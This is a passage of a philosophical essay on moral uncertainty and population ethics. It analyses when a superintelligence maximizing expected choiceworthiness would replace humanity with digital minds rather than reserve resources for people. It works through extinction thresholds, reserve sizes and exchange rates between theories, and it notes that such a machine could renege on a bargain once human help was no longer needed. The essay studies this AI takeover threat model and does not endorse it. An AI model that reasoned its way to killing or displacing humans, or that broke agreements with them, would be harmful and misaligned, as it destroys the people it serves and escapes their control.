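In the second scenario, a generation can make itself slightly better off by taking a small risk of human extinction. On the total view, the expected loss from this risk grows without limit as the number of people who would live in the future increases. Taking the risk is better on some other axiologies, but only by a limited amount. On a presentist view, for example, the benefit cannot exceed what the present generation gains.

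In the third scenario, the people alive at the time give up some well-being so that $n$ new settlements can exist on other planets. On a person-affecting view, this is worse by the amount of the sacrifice, which does not depend on $n$. It may also be worse on the average view if the settlers would be less happy than people on Earth, but that loss is limited too, because the average can never fall below the settlers' own level. On the total view, the gain increases with every settlement.

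The mathematics has the same form in all three cases. Let $S_T(n)$ be the stakes on the total view and $S_i(n)$ the stakes on a rival that disagrees with it. When the agent adds one person, $S_T$ stays fixed while $S_i$ shrinks toward zero. In the other two scenarios, $S_T$ grows without bound while $S_i$ stays below some ceiling. Either way, the ratio

$$\frac{S_T(n)}{S_i(n)} \to \infty$$

as the relevant population grows. Multiplying the numerator by a small credence and the denominator by a large one only changes how many people it takes for the total view to win. Changing the exchange rate between the theories has the same limited effect, as long as the rate does not itself vary with the size of the population.

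Greaves and Ord add that the total view's lead only increases as the population grows, so once its favored option ranks first, it continues to rank first. In the extinction and settlement cases, the lead also grows without limit, so the agent doesn't need to be sure that her action will work. A slight increase in the chance of settling space can be enough if the settlements would be large.

### How large the population must be

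Greaves and Ord work through two cases to test whether a theorem about infinite limits has any bearing on real decisions. In both cases, an agent divides her credence between the total view and a person-affecting theory. They assume that both theories put the same value on improving an existing person's life.

In the extinction-risk example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, each living for 100 years. That makes 70 trillion future lives. The present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of each person's lifetime well-being, a sacrifice equal to 7 million full lives. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the future lives is worth 700 million lives. The total view also subtracts the 7 million, leaving a net gain of 693 million lives, or 99 times the loss under the person-affecting theory.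 The agent should therefore make the sacrifice if she thinks the total view is more than about one percent as likely as its rival.

In the space settlement example, humans could settle one planet in a million in our galaxy, or about 100,000 planets. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total gain would be $100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 10 million Earth-centuries, where one Earth-century is a century of life for everyone on Earth. The people who launch the settlements would give up 10 percent of their quality of life for a century, a loss of 0.1 Earth-centuries. The gain would therefore be 100 million times the loss.

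Greaves and Ord slightly overstate their case when they say that the total view would prevail at any remotely reasonable credence even with much less favorable numbers, such as ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each. The same arithmetic then gives a ratio of only 49 to 1, so someone with one percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the person-affecting theory would stay on Earth. One percent is roughly the lowest credence that Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer could have in the total view and its critical-level relatives. The original ratio of 100 million to 1, however, leaves a great deal of room for error, and the ratio for digital minds around the Sun is another 24 million times larger. All these ratios depend on the assumed exchange rate, and Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off" if the agent instead scales the theories to give them equal influence.

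### Averaging the critical levels

Critical-level views are the only family on the list that the total view does not simply swamp. Like the total view, they give each additional life the same value however many lives there are, so their stakes also grow without limit. The total view is itself a critical-level view with $\alpha = 0$.

When an agent has credence in several of these views, they merge. Suppose she has credence $p_i$ in the view with critical level $\alpha_i$, and that all of them use the same unit of well-being. Their combined contribution to the expected value of a population is

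$$\sum_i p_i(\bar{w} - \alpha_i)\,n = P(\bar{w} - \bar{\alpha})\,n$$

where $P$ is her total credence in the family and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the critical levels, weighted by her credence in each. Greaves and Ord give the example of 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a view with critical level $\alpha$. The agent should act as if she had 50 percent credence in a single view with a critical level of $\alpha/5$.

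Strictly speaking, this merged view takes over in large populations. MacAskill and colleagues point out that its critical level must lie between zero and the highest critical level among the views. No plausible view has a critical level below zero, because such a view would imply that it is good to create some people whose lives are not worth living.

A population of mediocre lives can reverse the result. Each new person whose welfare falls below the merged critical level makes the outcome worse, so the case against creating such people grows without limit as their number rises. Suppose the merged level is 10 and a typical human life scores 50. Filling the Sun's surroundings with $10^{25}$ digital minds at 5 would be a catastrophe, but filling the same space with minds at 50 would be an enormous gain. The critical level would hardly protect humans, because the superintelligence designs the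 minds and could build fewer of them with longer or happier lives. A high critical level would protect humans only if it exceeded the welfare of any mind the superintelligence could build, and human lives would then probably fall below it too.

The merged view also has a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Ord call it the *Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion*, where "effective" refers to the ranking the uncertain agent should use in practice. It says that for any population, however large and happy, the agent should rank above it some other population in which no life is more than barely above the merged critical level. The conclusion is "weak" because that level may be well above the point at which a life becomes worth living. But if the agent's credence in this family is mostly in the total view, the merged level is close to zero and the difference hardly matters.

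A theory held at low credence can determine the choice even when the populations are not astronomically large. Suppose an agent has 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the average view, and is choosing between 10 billion people with well-being of 100 and a much larger population with well-being of 1. The two theories are scaled so that they assign the same value to raising everyone in the first population by one point. The larger population then has higher expected choiceworthiness once it exceeds about 99 trillion people, a tiny fraction of the minds that the Sun could power. A superintelligence that reasoned this way might therefore replace flourishing humans with a much larger number of barely contented minds, if that was the most efficient way to produce well-being, even though it was 99 percent sure that this made the world worse.

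Greaves and Ord find this conclusion somewhat easier to accept than Parfit's original. On most other axiologies the happy population is better, but only modestly, while on the total view a sufficiently large population of barely good lives is far better. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason, which a critic of the total view lacks, to choose the larger population. Greaves and Ord still expect many readers to find the conclusion repugnant, and some to reject MEC because of it.

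### From preventing extinction to causing it

In the cases Greaves and Ord examine, their result favors avoiding extinction and settling other planets, even for someone who doubts that future people matter. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, likewise notes that consequentialists who hold the total view should care almost exclusively about the long-run future of the human race. But the total view gives human well-being no special weight, and Greaves and Ord's formulas for the extinction case count future people without specifying their species. The formulas count against extinction only because it leaves the future empty, which is no longer true if happier or more numerous beings could take humanity's place.

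Replace is close to an extreme version of the settlement scenario, in which people alive at the time make a sacrifice so that a far larger population can exist. If launching the settlements took a whole century of life from everyone on Earth, rather than a tenth of that century's quality, and Greaves and Ord's figures for the settlements stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 100 million to 1 to about 10 million to 1. The total view would still determine the recommendation at almost any credence. Greaves and Ord do not consider this version. They defend their own scenarios partly by saying that the recommendations are not repugnant and overturn only mild preferences, which would be hard to say of this one.

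Their list of axiologies gives little support for choosing Reserve over Replace. Under Reserve, the superintelligence has already filled everything outside the humans' share with digital minds. Replacing the humans as well would barely change average welfare, and the population is already so large that variable value views give almost no weight to more people. Average and variable value views are therefore nearly indifferent, and they lean toward Replace if digital minds are happier than humans. Critical-level views strongly favor Replace if the digital minds are well enough off.

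The two remaining views, both person-affecting, do count the deaths of existing people. But as MacAskill and colleagues explain, such views give no reason against creating happy people that could offset the reasons other views give for it. Their only reason against Replace is the well-being that living humans would lose. If sudden extinction takes 40 years of a possible century from each of them, $k$ is 0.4, and the threshold for $p/q$ falls to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

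### Rights and prohibitions

Most people who object to killing everyone would appeal to a human right not to be killed rather than to the 40 years of life each person would lose. Greaves and Ord's result doesn't cover this objection, because they compare only axiologies, and someone who accepts the total view may still think that some ways of bringing about the better outcome are forbidden. If the superintelligence were certain that killing is prohibited and treated the prohibition as a limit on its options, it could agree that a world of digital minds would be better and still leave humans alone.

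An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness over all of morality is also uncertain about the prohibition on killing, so it has to put the wrongness of killing into the sum as a finite or infinite number. Greaves and Ord leave open how their approach extends to this kind of uncertainty. The threshold formula covers it if $k$ is the full wrongness of a killing and $p$ is the credence in total utilitarianism, which is lower than the credence in the total view alone. If the agent has 10 percent credence in the total view and, given that view, 10 percent credence that nothing forbids killing for the greater good, then $p$ is one percent. This is still more than 20 million times the threshold for $k$ = one million.

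Some philosophers think that when outcomes differ enough in value, that difference also determines what we ought to do. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) holds that the value of our options depends mainly on their effects on the far future, and outlines an argument that any plausible non-consequentialist theory implies a matching claim about our duties. But a duty to benefit the far future is much easier to accept than permission to kill everyone alive for its sake, and a defender of rights can accept the first without the second.

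Greaves and Ord also set aside theories that only rank outcomes without measuring the gaps between them, theories on which some outcomes are not comparable, and theories with cyclic rankings. They call this a serious restriction, since a reasonable person should have some credence in such theories. The restriction matters here because a human-protective theory might well be one of those excluded. For instance, someone could hold that the loss of humanity and the happiness of digital minds cannot be measured on a common scale, and the theorem does not cover how an agent should weigh that view.

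### How a rival theory could escape swamping

According to Greaves and Ord, a rival axiology can avoid being swamped in the limit only if it counts the option that the total view favors as worse by an amount that also grows without bound as the population grows. They show that such an axiology is mathematically possible with a "Reverse Total View", which gives each outcome the negative of its value on the total view, but nobody believes this view. They know of no serious candidate apart from critical-level views and doubt that there is another.

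An ordinary prohibition on killing does not meet the condition, even with a very large $k$. The wrong of killing 8 billion people is 8 billion times $k$, whether ten billion or $10^{25}$ digital minds replace them. The prohibition can still protect humans in a particular case, because the share of resources they keep is finite, but only with a weight like the 24 trillion in the table.

The result changes if the human population also grows. Knutsson, in an online exchange about utilitarianism, discusses a thought experiment in which nearly all humans become utilitarians and settle the whole universe before someone invents a technology for killing and replacing them. There would then be far more people to kill. If humans had filled the space around the Sun, digital minds could outnumber them by only about two million to one. With $k$ at one million, the threshold for $p/q$ would be about one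 half, so Replace would win only if total utilitarianism were at least half as likely as the protective theory. Adding more stars full of humans would raise the stakes equally on both sides, so the threshold would stay the same. To protect the 8 billion humans alive now, a theory would have to count their replacement as increasingly bad, without limit, as the number of minds that could live in their place grew.

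## Whether sparing humans is cheap enough to survive the calculation

Replace won easily in most of the calculations above because sparing humans meant leaving them a whole star, which is more than 8 billion people need. If the superintelligence reserves only what they need to live, killing them is as wrong as before, but the gain by total utilitarian standards is much smaller.

Two published proposals rely on leaving humans a small share, but the shares differ enormously in size. Bostrom's Milky Way preserve would give humans about one part in $10^{11}$ of the galaxies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a mixed policy that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. The human share under the mixed policy is ten million times Bostrom's fraction, and would come to two million of the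 20 billion galaxies that a civilization from Earth could affect.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the mixed policy gives a total utilitarian about 99.99 percent of the best possible outcome. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90 percent as good as owning everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even a tiny share would be worth a great deal. They recommend the policy partly as a hedge against moral error. However, they say that, depending on how an agent handles moral uncertainty, the most choiceworthy course might be to give everything to super-beneficiaries even if she doubts that this is best, or to set something aside for existing humans even if she thinks they should probably get nothing. They find the set-aside more plausible but do not work out which decision rule would lead to it.

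Bostrom arrives at his preserve differently. He supposes that utilitarianism is true, which would make the preserve wrong, but says he would still be inclined to prefer it. He acknowledges that this means not always putting morality first. Because his compromise is between morality and human interests, it gives a machine whose only goal is to do what is right little reason to keep the preserve.

### Fractions and amounts

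Bostrom calls the good that remains outside the preserve "nearly-as-great" in fractional terms. Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that the fraction is irrelevant, because the worlds with and without the preserve differ only inside the Milky Way. He supposes that the preserve might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings where there could have been $10^{45}$ even happier ones. If utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would then be a far greater wrong than anything anyone has done on Earth. Defending that choice by pointing to the hundred billion other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. Like Bostrom, Häggström prefers the preserve, but he denies that this preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

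On the total view Häggström is right, because the value of each region is independent of the others. Let $V$ be the value of using everything and $v$ the value of using the humans' share. The utilitarian stakes between Replace and Reserve are

$$V - (V - v) = v$$

A universe a trillion times larger would make the humans' fraction a trillion times smaller without changing $v$ at all.

Scoring policies in percentages favors sparing humans because it removes the difference in stakes between the theories by stipulation. Suppose the best policy under each theory scores 100 on that theory and 0 on the other. With credence $p$ in total utilitarianism, the mixed policy scores $99.99p + 90(1-p)$ and giving everything to digital minds scores $100p$, so the mixed policy wins unless $p$ is above about 99.989 percent. This scoring assumes that a universe full of bliss matters no more under total utilitarianism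 than humanity's fortunes matter under the human-protective theory. That is one possible exchange rate between the theories, but an agent that measures both in lives has to compare how many lives are at stake under each.

Proportions are the right measure for some decisions. Whole galaxies drift out of reach every year as the universe expands, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters when deciding whether to delay expansion into space, and it is only about one part in five billion per year. For 20 billion galaxies, that is about four a year. A year of caution is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching the rest by more than one in five billion, however valuable the galaxies are. The size of the future cancels here because it is on both sides of the comparison, but it would not cancel if one side were the deaths of 8 billion people.

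A superintelligence also has no reason to give up a share of its resources just because the share is small. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford to give the money, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky is writing about machines that do not care about humans, and he grants that a machine that did care could keep us alive using very little of its resources. The morally uncertain superintelligence falls between these two cases, because it cares about humans in proportion to its credence in theories that protect them.

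### What a smaller reserve costs

The following illustrative figures are based on 20 watts per digital mind, 8 billion humans, and a reserve that lasts one lifetime. As before, $k$ is the weight of killing one person, measured in lives' worth of well-being, and $p/q$ is the ratio of the agent's credence in total utilitarianism to its credence in the protective theory.

| What humans keep | Power per person | Digital minds forgone per person | Replace wins when $p/q$ exceeds |
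|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Sun | $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ watts | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{-16} \times k$ |
| 0.01% of the Sun's output | $4.8 \times 10^{12}$ watts | $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12} \times k$ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth ($1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts) | 21 million watts | about 1 million | $10^{-6} \times k$ |
| 10 kilowatts each | 10,000 watts | 500 | $k/500$ |

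In the last row, at equal credence, sparing humans wins if killing a person is worse than losing 500 happy lives. With $k$ at 1,000, the earlier figure for ordinary morality, Replace wins only if total utilitarianism is more than twice as likely as the protective theory. With the whole Sun in reserve and the same $k$, a one in 2.4 trillion chance that total utilitarianism is true was enough for Replace to win.

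The minimum is lower than even 10 kilowatts. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body uses 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. Each person's 100 watts would run five digital minds, four more than the one human life it supports, so at equal credence sparing humans would win once $k$ exceeded four. But a superintelligence would need more than 100 watts to produce 100 watts of food, and people need more than food.

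Ten kilowatts per person is roughly what an American uses today, counting all fuels. For 8 billion people, that comes to about one part in two thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would not keep the oceans warm or the forests growing. A reserve this small would therefore have to be an enclosed habitat of some kind rather than the planet we live on. That might be acceptable under a theory that only forbids killing, but it would be wrong under one that values wild nature or people's hold on their own homes. The superintelligence would spare the rest of Earth's sunlight only if its credence in the second kind of theory justified giving up about a million minds per person.

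More efficient minds make every reserve more expensive. If $R$ is the power reserved per person, $w$ the power each digital mind needs, $h$ how well off it is compared with a human, and $T$ the number of lifetimes the reserve lasts, Replace wins when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{k\,w}{R\,h\,T}$$

If the minds ran on a thousandth of a brain's power, the 500 in the table would become 500,000. If they were also ten times as happy as we are, it would become 5 million. A superintelligence would presumably keep improving its designs, so a reserve that passed the test one year could fail it the next.

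### How long humans would need it

Duration is the largest of these factors. If humans kept their 10 kilowatts for a billion years, 5 billion fewer lives would be lived for each person alive today. Even with $k$ at one million, Replace would have the higher expected choiceworthiness if total utilitarianism were more than 1/5,000 as likely as the protective theory.

Instead of killing everyone now or providing for humans forever, the superintelligence could support everyone now alive until they died naturally and then take back the resources, provided people chose not to have children. Shiller's proposal for a voluntary last generation works this way. This arrangement avoids the killing and requires a reserve for only one lifetime, so at 10 kilowatts it beats Replace under the conditions in the table. A theory on which only the killing is wrong would give the superintelligence no reason to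 extend the reserve further. To have such a reason, it would need credence in a theory on which the end of humanity is itself terrible, or on which people have a right to raise children.

The figures also rest on the assumption that leaving humans a share of resources loses only what that share could have produced by itself. That may be false at the start, when the superintelligence needs energy to begin settling space. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about a superintelligence that has the values its designers intended. The post calculates that, at Bostrom's rate of $10^{29}$ lives lost per second, a delay of 0.1 attoseconds (a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of a second) loses about as many lives as there are people on Earth. The superintelligence could not ask anyone's consent in that time, let alone wait while people moved into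 computers.

Suppose that preparing the expansion takes ten years and all of the Sun's power, and that any power left to humans slows it in proportion. Leaving each human ten kilowatts would delay the expansion by about 70 microseconds. On Bostrom's figure, that delay would lose $7 \times 10^{24}$ lives, or roughly $8 \times 10^{14}$ for each living human instead of 500. Sparing humans would then lose nearly as many lives as giving them the Sun. This result depends on whether energy limits the expansion. If a small part of the Sun's output can launch all the probes needed, the humans' share delays nothing and the figure of 500 stands. Otherwise, humans are in most danger in the first few years.

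A commenter on the post objects that a policy of always sacrificing the present for a greater future never reaches any of those futures. The reply in the discussion is that the reachable universe and its usable energy are finite, so the sacrifices must eventually end. This answers the objection, but people would still be sacrificed before then.

### Waiting for better moral evidence

Replacing humans is irreversible, whereas a superintelligence that spares them can still replace them later. *Option value*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how economists analyze irreversible investments. The chance to learn more strengthens the case for waiting, though an investment may be profitable enough that the investor should make it anyway.

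MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to moral questions. The value of a piece of moral information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision the agent would make with it, minus that of the decision she would make without it. In their example, a foundation can spend 10 million dollars on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on a campaign to get hens out of cages. The director has 99 percent credence that better conditions for hens are worth nothing, and one percent credence that they are worth enough to make the campaign equivalent to 3.8 million years of healthy human life. The campaign's expected value is 38,000 years, so she should buy the nets. But there is a one percent chance that a reliable answer would let her do an additional 3.7 million years' worth of good, so she should be willing to pay up to 3.7 million dollars for it.

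The superintelligence can make a similar calculation. Say that its reserve forgoes $g$ digital minds per person and would last $T$ lifetimes if it were permanent, and that the machine will learn for certain which theory is true after $t$ lifetimes. Per person, replacing humans now has an expected value of $pgT - qk$ compared with never doing it. Waiting for the answer and then acting on it has a value of $pg(T-t)$. Waiting is better when

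$$\frac{p}{q} < \frac{k}{g\,t}$$

Because $T$ has dropped out, the superintelligence has to justify only the length of the wait, even if billions of years of digital life are at stake afterward. With equal credences and $k$ at one million, it should be willing to wait 200,000 years for the answer if humans use 10 kilowatts each, a little under a century if they use all of Earth's sunlight, and about 1.3 seconds if they use the Sun's entire output.

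Moral arguments never settle anything with certainty, however, and weaker evidence is worth much less. MacAskill and colleagues find that if the philosophical literature is right 90 percent of the time, the director should pay at most $2.3 million to consult it. At 75 percent reliability, the figure falls to about $300,000, and at 70 percent it is zero, because the evidence could not change her decision. Even a verdict in favor of the hens would raise her credence from one percent to only 2.3 percent, and she would still buy the nets.

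For humans, the case for waiting can fail because the enormous stakes that seem to make moral knowledge so valuable also make the superintelligence ignore any evidence it is likely to get. If it starts with equal credences, $k$ is 1,000, and humans use all of Earth's sunlight for one lifetime, Replace wins unless total utilitarianism is less than about a thousandth as likely as its rival. Evidence against total utilitarianism would therefore have to be about 99.9 percent reliable to save anyone. If humans have the whole Sun and $k$ is one million, the evidence could be wrong only once in 2.4 billion times. If humans use only 10 kilowatts each and $k$ is 1,000, sparing them already wins at equal credences, and further research could only put them in danger.

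An agent that follows MEC may turn down information even when it is free and perfectly reliable. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) describes Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or give it up for a coin toss that pays 96 or nothing. She is evenly split between ordinary expected utility theory, which values the toss at 48, and a risk-averse theory, which values it at 24. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct before she chooses. Averaging the two theories' valuations gives the toss 36, the sticker 32 and consulting the oracle only 31. This happens because each theory's valuation of consulting the oracle includes what she would do if the other theory turned out to be correct. Russell considers a modified rule that counts each theory's valuation only in the cases where that theory is correct, and consulting the oracle then scores 40. Rita is uncertain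 about attitudes to risk rather than about killing, and the problem does not arise in the simple two-theory calculation above. It could arise for a superintelligence that was also unsure how much caution morality requires.

Total utilitarians have another reason to wait. Bostrom argued that they should accept millions of years of delay for a small reduction in the risk of permanent failure. The same reasoning applies to keeping humans as a safeguard. Giving 8 billion people ten kilowatts each would take about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. Humans would be worth keeping if their presence made the machine even slightly more likely to notice that it was filling the solar system with the wrong kind of minds. The proportion is the right measure here because the loss and the gain are both fractions of the same future. A total utilitarian machine that was certain to succeed without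 humans would not have this reason to keep them. Even without that certainty, it would not need 8 billion people if a few thousand, or good enough records, worked as well.

None of this favors Halt. Bostrom points out that those who care mainly about people already alive have reason to want technology to advance quickly, since some people alive now might otherwise die before it can extend their lives. Under Reserve, the superintelligence can help these people while it considers what to do with their share.

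### Why values cannot trade inside one agent

People with different values often do better by trading than by fighting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a large group with common-sense moral views and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The common-sense group turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and each side gets almost everything it wants. Trade works well because one group is easily satisfied and the other always wants more. Two groups that both want more without limit gain less from trade, unless they find a use of resources that both value highly. Forethought suggests providing for the easily satisfied views, since this would take only a small fraction of resources.

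MEC puts each galaxy, including the Milky Way, to the use with the highest value after weighting by credence. Suppose the superintelligence has 90 percent credence in the common-sense view and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. It will then put the Milky Way to total utilitarian use if the gain according to total utilitarianism is more than nine times the loss according to the common-sense view. Two groups of people who held these views could trade instead. If the common-sense group owned 18 billion galaxies and the utilitarian group owned 2 billion, the common-sense group could give up distant galaxies it hardly cares about in return for a secure hold on the Milky Way. MEC doesn't allow for such a trade, because 90 percent credence in a theory doesn't reserve 90 percent of the galaxies for that theory's preferred use.

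Under MEC, a moral theory affects the decision only through its credence and its stakes. It has no representative who could refuse a deal, hold out for better terms or fall back on what the theory had without one. The lack of representatives also rules out threats, which Forethought regards as a serious danger of bargaining between groups. Representatives in a moral parliament could agree to the bargain, but a machine that made decisions that way would not be following MEC.

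Humans could try to trade with the superintelligence, but they would need to offer something it wanted and could not get elsewhere with fewer resources. Yudkowsky considers the economist's reply that comparative advantage lets even the less productive party gain from trade, but that principle applies only if both parties go on existing. Some horses were slaughtered after cars replaced them because their work was not worth the cost of their hay. Humans are likewise unlikely to turn sunlight into anything a superintelligence values as efficiently as it could. They would have more to offer before it took control, or if several superintelligences with different values were competing for resources and some of them cared about humans. Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to moral trade, and a single superintelligence in control of everything would be an extreme case.

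An early bargain would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish than to keep one side from later overriding the other's interests. A superintelligence that agreed to a reserve while it still needed human help could redo the calculation once it no longer did, and it would weigh its promise only by how strongly its moral theories objected to breaking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want the arrangement to continue, though they worry that designing minds to consent may be unacceptable.

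If well-being includes getting what one wants, such minds would change the utilitarian side of the calculation too. Taking back 10 kilowatts from each human would free enough power for 4 trillion new minds in total. With $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ minds already living around the Sun, that gain would disappear if losing humanity reduced each mind's well-being by the equivalent of one millisecond of happy life. A total utilitarian superintelligence that designed its own population would have no reason to give them that attachment, so someone else would have to give it to them first.

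## How the exchange rate between moral theories is set

Every threshold so far depends on $k$, the weight of killing one person measured in lives' worth of well-being. The calculations assumed a value for $k$. They also assumed that a protective theory and total utilitarianism measure lives in the same unit, which is harder to defend because most moral theories have no defined unit.

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls a theory *cardinal* if it determines how large the gaps between options are relative to one another. Multiplying all of a cardinal theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the theory unchanged, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But multiplying one theory's scores can change which option comes out best when scores are summed across several theories.

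Greaves and Ord show this with two small populations and an agent who is evenly split between the total and average views.

| Population | Average well-being | People | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

If she takes these numbers at face value, B is ahead by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25, or 87.5. But scores of 50 million for A and 25 million for B represent the average view equally well, and they put A ahead by about 12.5 million. A comes out ahead whenever she multiplies the average view's original scores by more than eight. Greaves and Ord say the whole approach is "doomed" if nothing constrains the scaling. The superintelligence has the same problem, since a large enough multiplier on the protective theory would lead it to save humans in any of the earlier tables.

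### The skeptics

Hudson, Gracely and Broome deny that such exchange rates exist, though MacAskill and colleagues describe Broome as holding only that theories are almost never comparable. The most general argument for skepticism starts from what a theory's scores mean. Saying that option B lies exactly halfway between A and C means that getting B for certain is as good as a coin toss between A and C. Such judgments fix the ratios between all the gaps in value within a theory, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing those gaps with another theory's.

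Skeptics also point to pairs of theories that ought to be easy to compare but aren't. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The same prioritarian ranking of options could mean that a prioritarian cares more than a utilitarian about the badly off, or that they care less about the well off.

Brian Hedden adds that a natural comparison, which counts a unit of total well-being the same as a unit of average well-being, can have absurd results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Under this comparison, the agent must adopt the policy unless she thinks the average view is about 12 billion times as likely as the total view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that when a factual hypothesis dominates a calculation, nobody concludes that the stakes must be lower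 than they seemed. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation made before physicists had checked it, but this was no reason to think that the destruction of the planet would be less bad.

They reply that the argument about units proves too much, because it would also rule out ordinary comparisons. For example, we say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, which compares the stakes under two moral views. A skeptic could say that this only compares where theft ranks among wrongs on each view. But that would make it hard to explain why someone who thinks animals probably don't have rights, but isn't sure, seems to have good reason not to eat chicken.

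If the skeptics are right, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) cannot choose between Replace and Reserve. It can still reject Halt, provided the protective theory ranks Reserve at least as high as Halt, because Reserve is then at least as good on both theories and better on one. To choose between Replace and Reserve, the superintelligence would need another rule. If it followed the theory it found most probable, humans would die whenever that theory was total utilitarianism, so skepticism about exchange rates does little to protect them.

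### Matching theories where they agree

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli have both suggested setting the exchange rate by finding a value on which the theories agree. The total view and a presentist view, for example, disagree about who counts but seem to agree on how good it is to improve an existing person's life. Greaves and Ord set that value equal on both views. The differences in value that each theory assigns between outcomes then determine every other comparison.

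The earlier calculations used this method, which is dangerous for humans because the total view's astronomical values count in full. A theory of rights can be matched to the total view in a similar way if it also values saving lives. If killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die on that theory, and both theories put the same value on a life saved, then $k$ is 1,000. But a strict Kantian theory can't be matched this way, because it recognizes duties and no quantities of welfare.

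Even when two theories have a lot in common, their points of agreement may imply different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Annie and Betty, who are the same age and will each live nine more years if given a drug. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one might serve as the shared unit. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view and 9 on the utilitarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the prioritarian view and still 9 on the utilitarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli later gave up this version of the proposal because of such inconsistencies.

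The total and average views have the same problem, with much larger consequences. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if the two views agree about the value of helping someone who is alone in the world, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, whereas if they agree in a world of $10^{100}$ people, the average view does. The illustrative calculations below apply this to the earlier choice between 10 billion people with well-being of 100 and a larger population with well-being of 1, for an agent with one percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the average view.

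| Size of the world in which both views value helping one person equally | The larger population wins when it exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 person | about 1 trillion |
| 10 billion people | about 99 trillion |
| $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ people (the Sun's capacity) | about $1.9 \times 10^{29}$ |
| $10^{100}$ people | about $10^{104}$ |

In the first two rows, the Sun could easily power enough barely contented minds to outweigh the happy population. In the third, that would take nearly 10,000 Suns. Neither view gives a reason to choose one row over another.

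Christian Tarsney's variant matches kinds of reasons instead of particular options. Two theories on which beauty has value, for example, would normally give equally strong reasons to promote it. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories. A unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. Matching the values across all three theories implies that one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney answers that an agent with these credences needs some further belief to explain why pleasure matters more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because a skeptic denies that the agent needs any such belief.

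Ross has also proposed inferring the relative stakes from a judgment about the right decision. If it is appropriate to follow a theory with 10 percent credence against a rival with 90 percent, the stakes on the first theory must be at least nine times as large. To use this method to protect humans, suppose we are sure that a superintelligence with 90 percent credence in a protective theory should leave humans the whole Sun. Then $k$, the wrong of killing one person measured in lives, must be at least a ninth of $2.4 \times 10^{15}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{14}$. With the same $k$, an agent who was 90 percent sure of utilitarianism would have to refuse to kill one person to save a trillion. MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross has the explanation backward. They argue that we judge that someone unsure about Peter Singer's demanding view of charity should donate because we already see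 how much is at stake if Singer is right.

Greaves and Ord mention a more permissive position, on which each agent must settle on an exchange rate but may choose it from a wide range. That is tolerable when philosophers are deciding how much to give away. But two superintelligences with the same evidence and credences could choose different rates, and neither would have made a mistake even if one spared humanity and the other did not.

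### Giving every theory equal say

Another approach uses only the pattern of each theory's scores, regardless of what the theory is about. Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so all theories have the same range. The percentage scores that made the mixed policy look attractive in the discussion of reserves are a form of this scaling.

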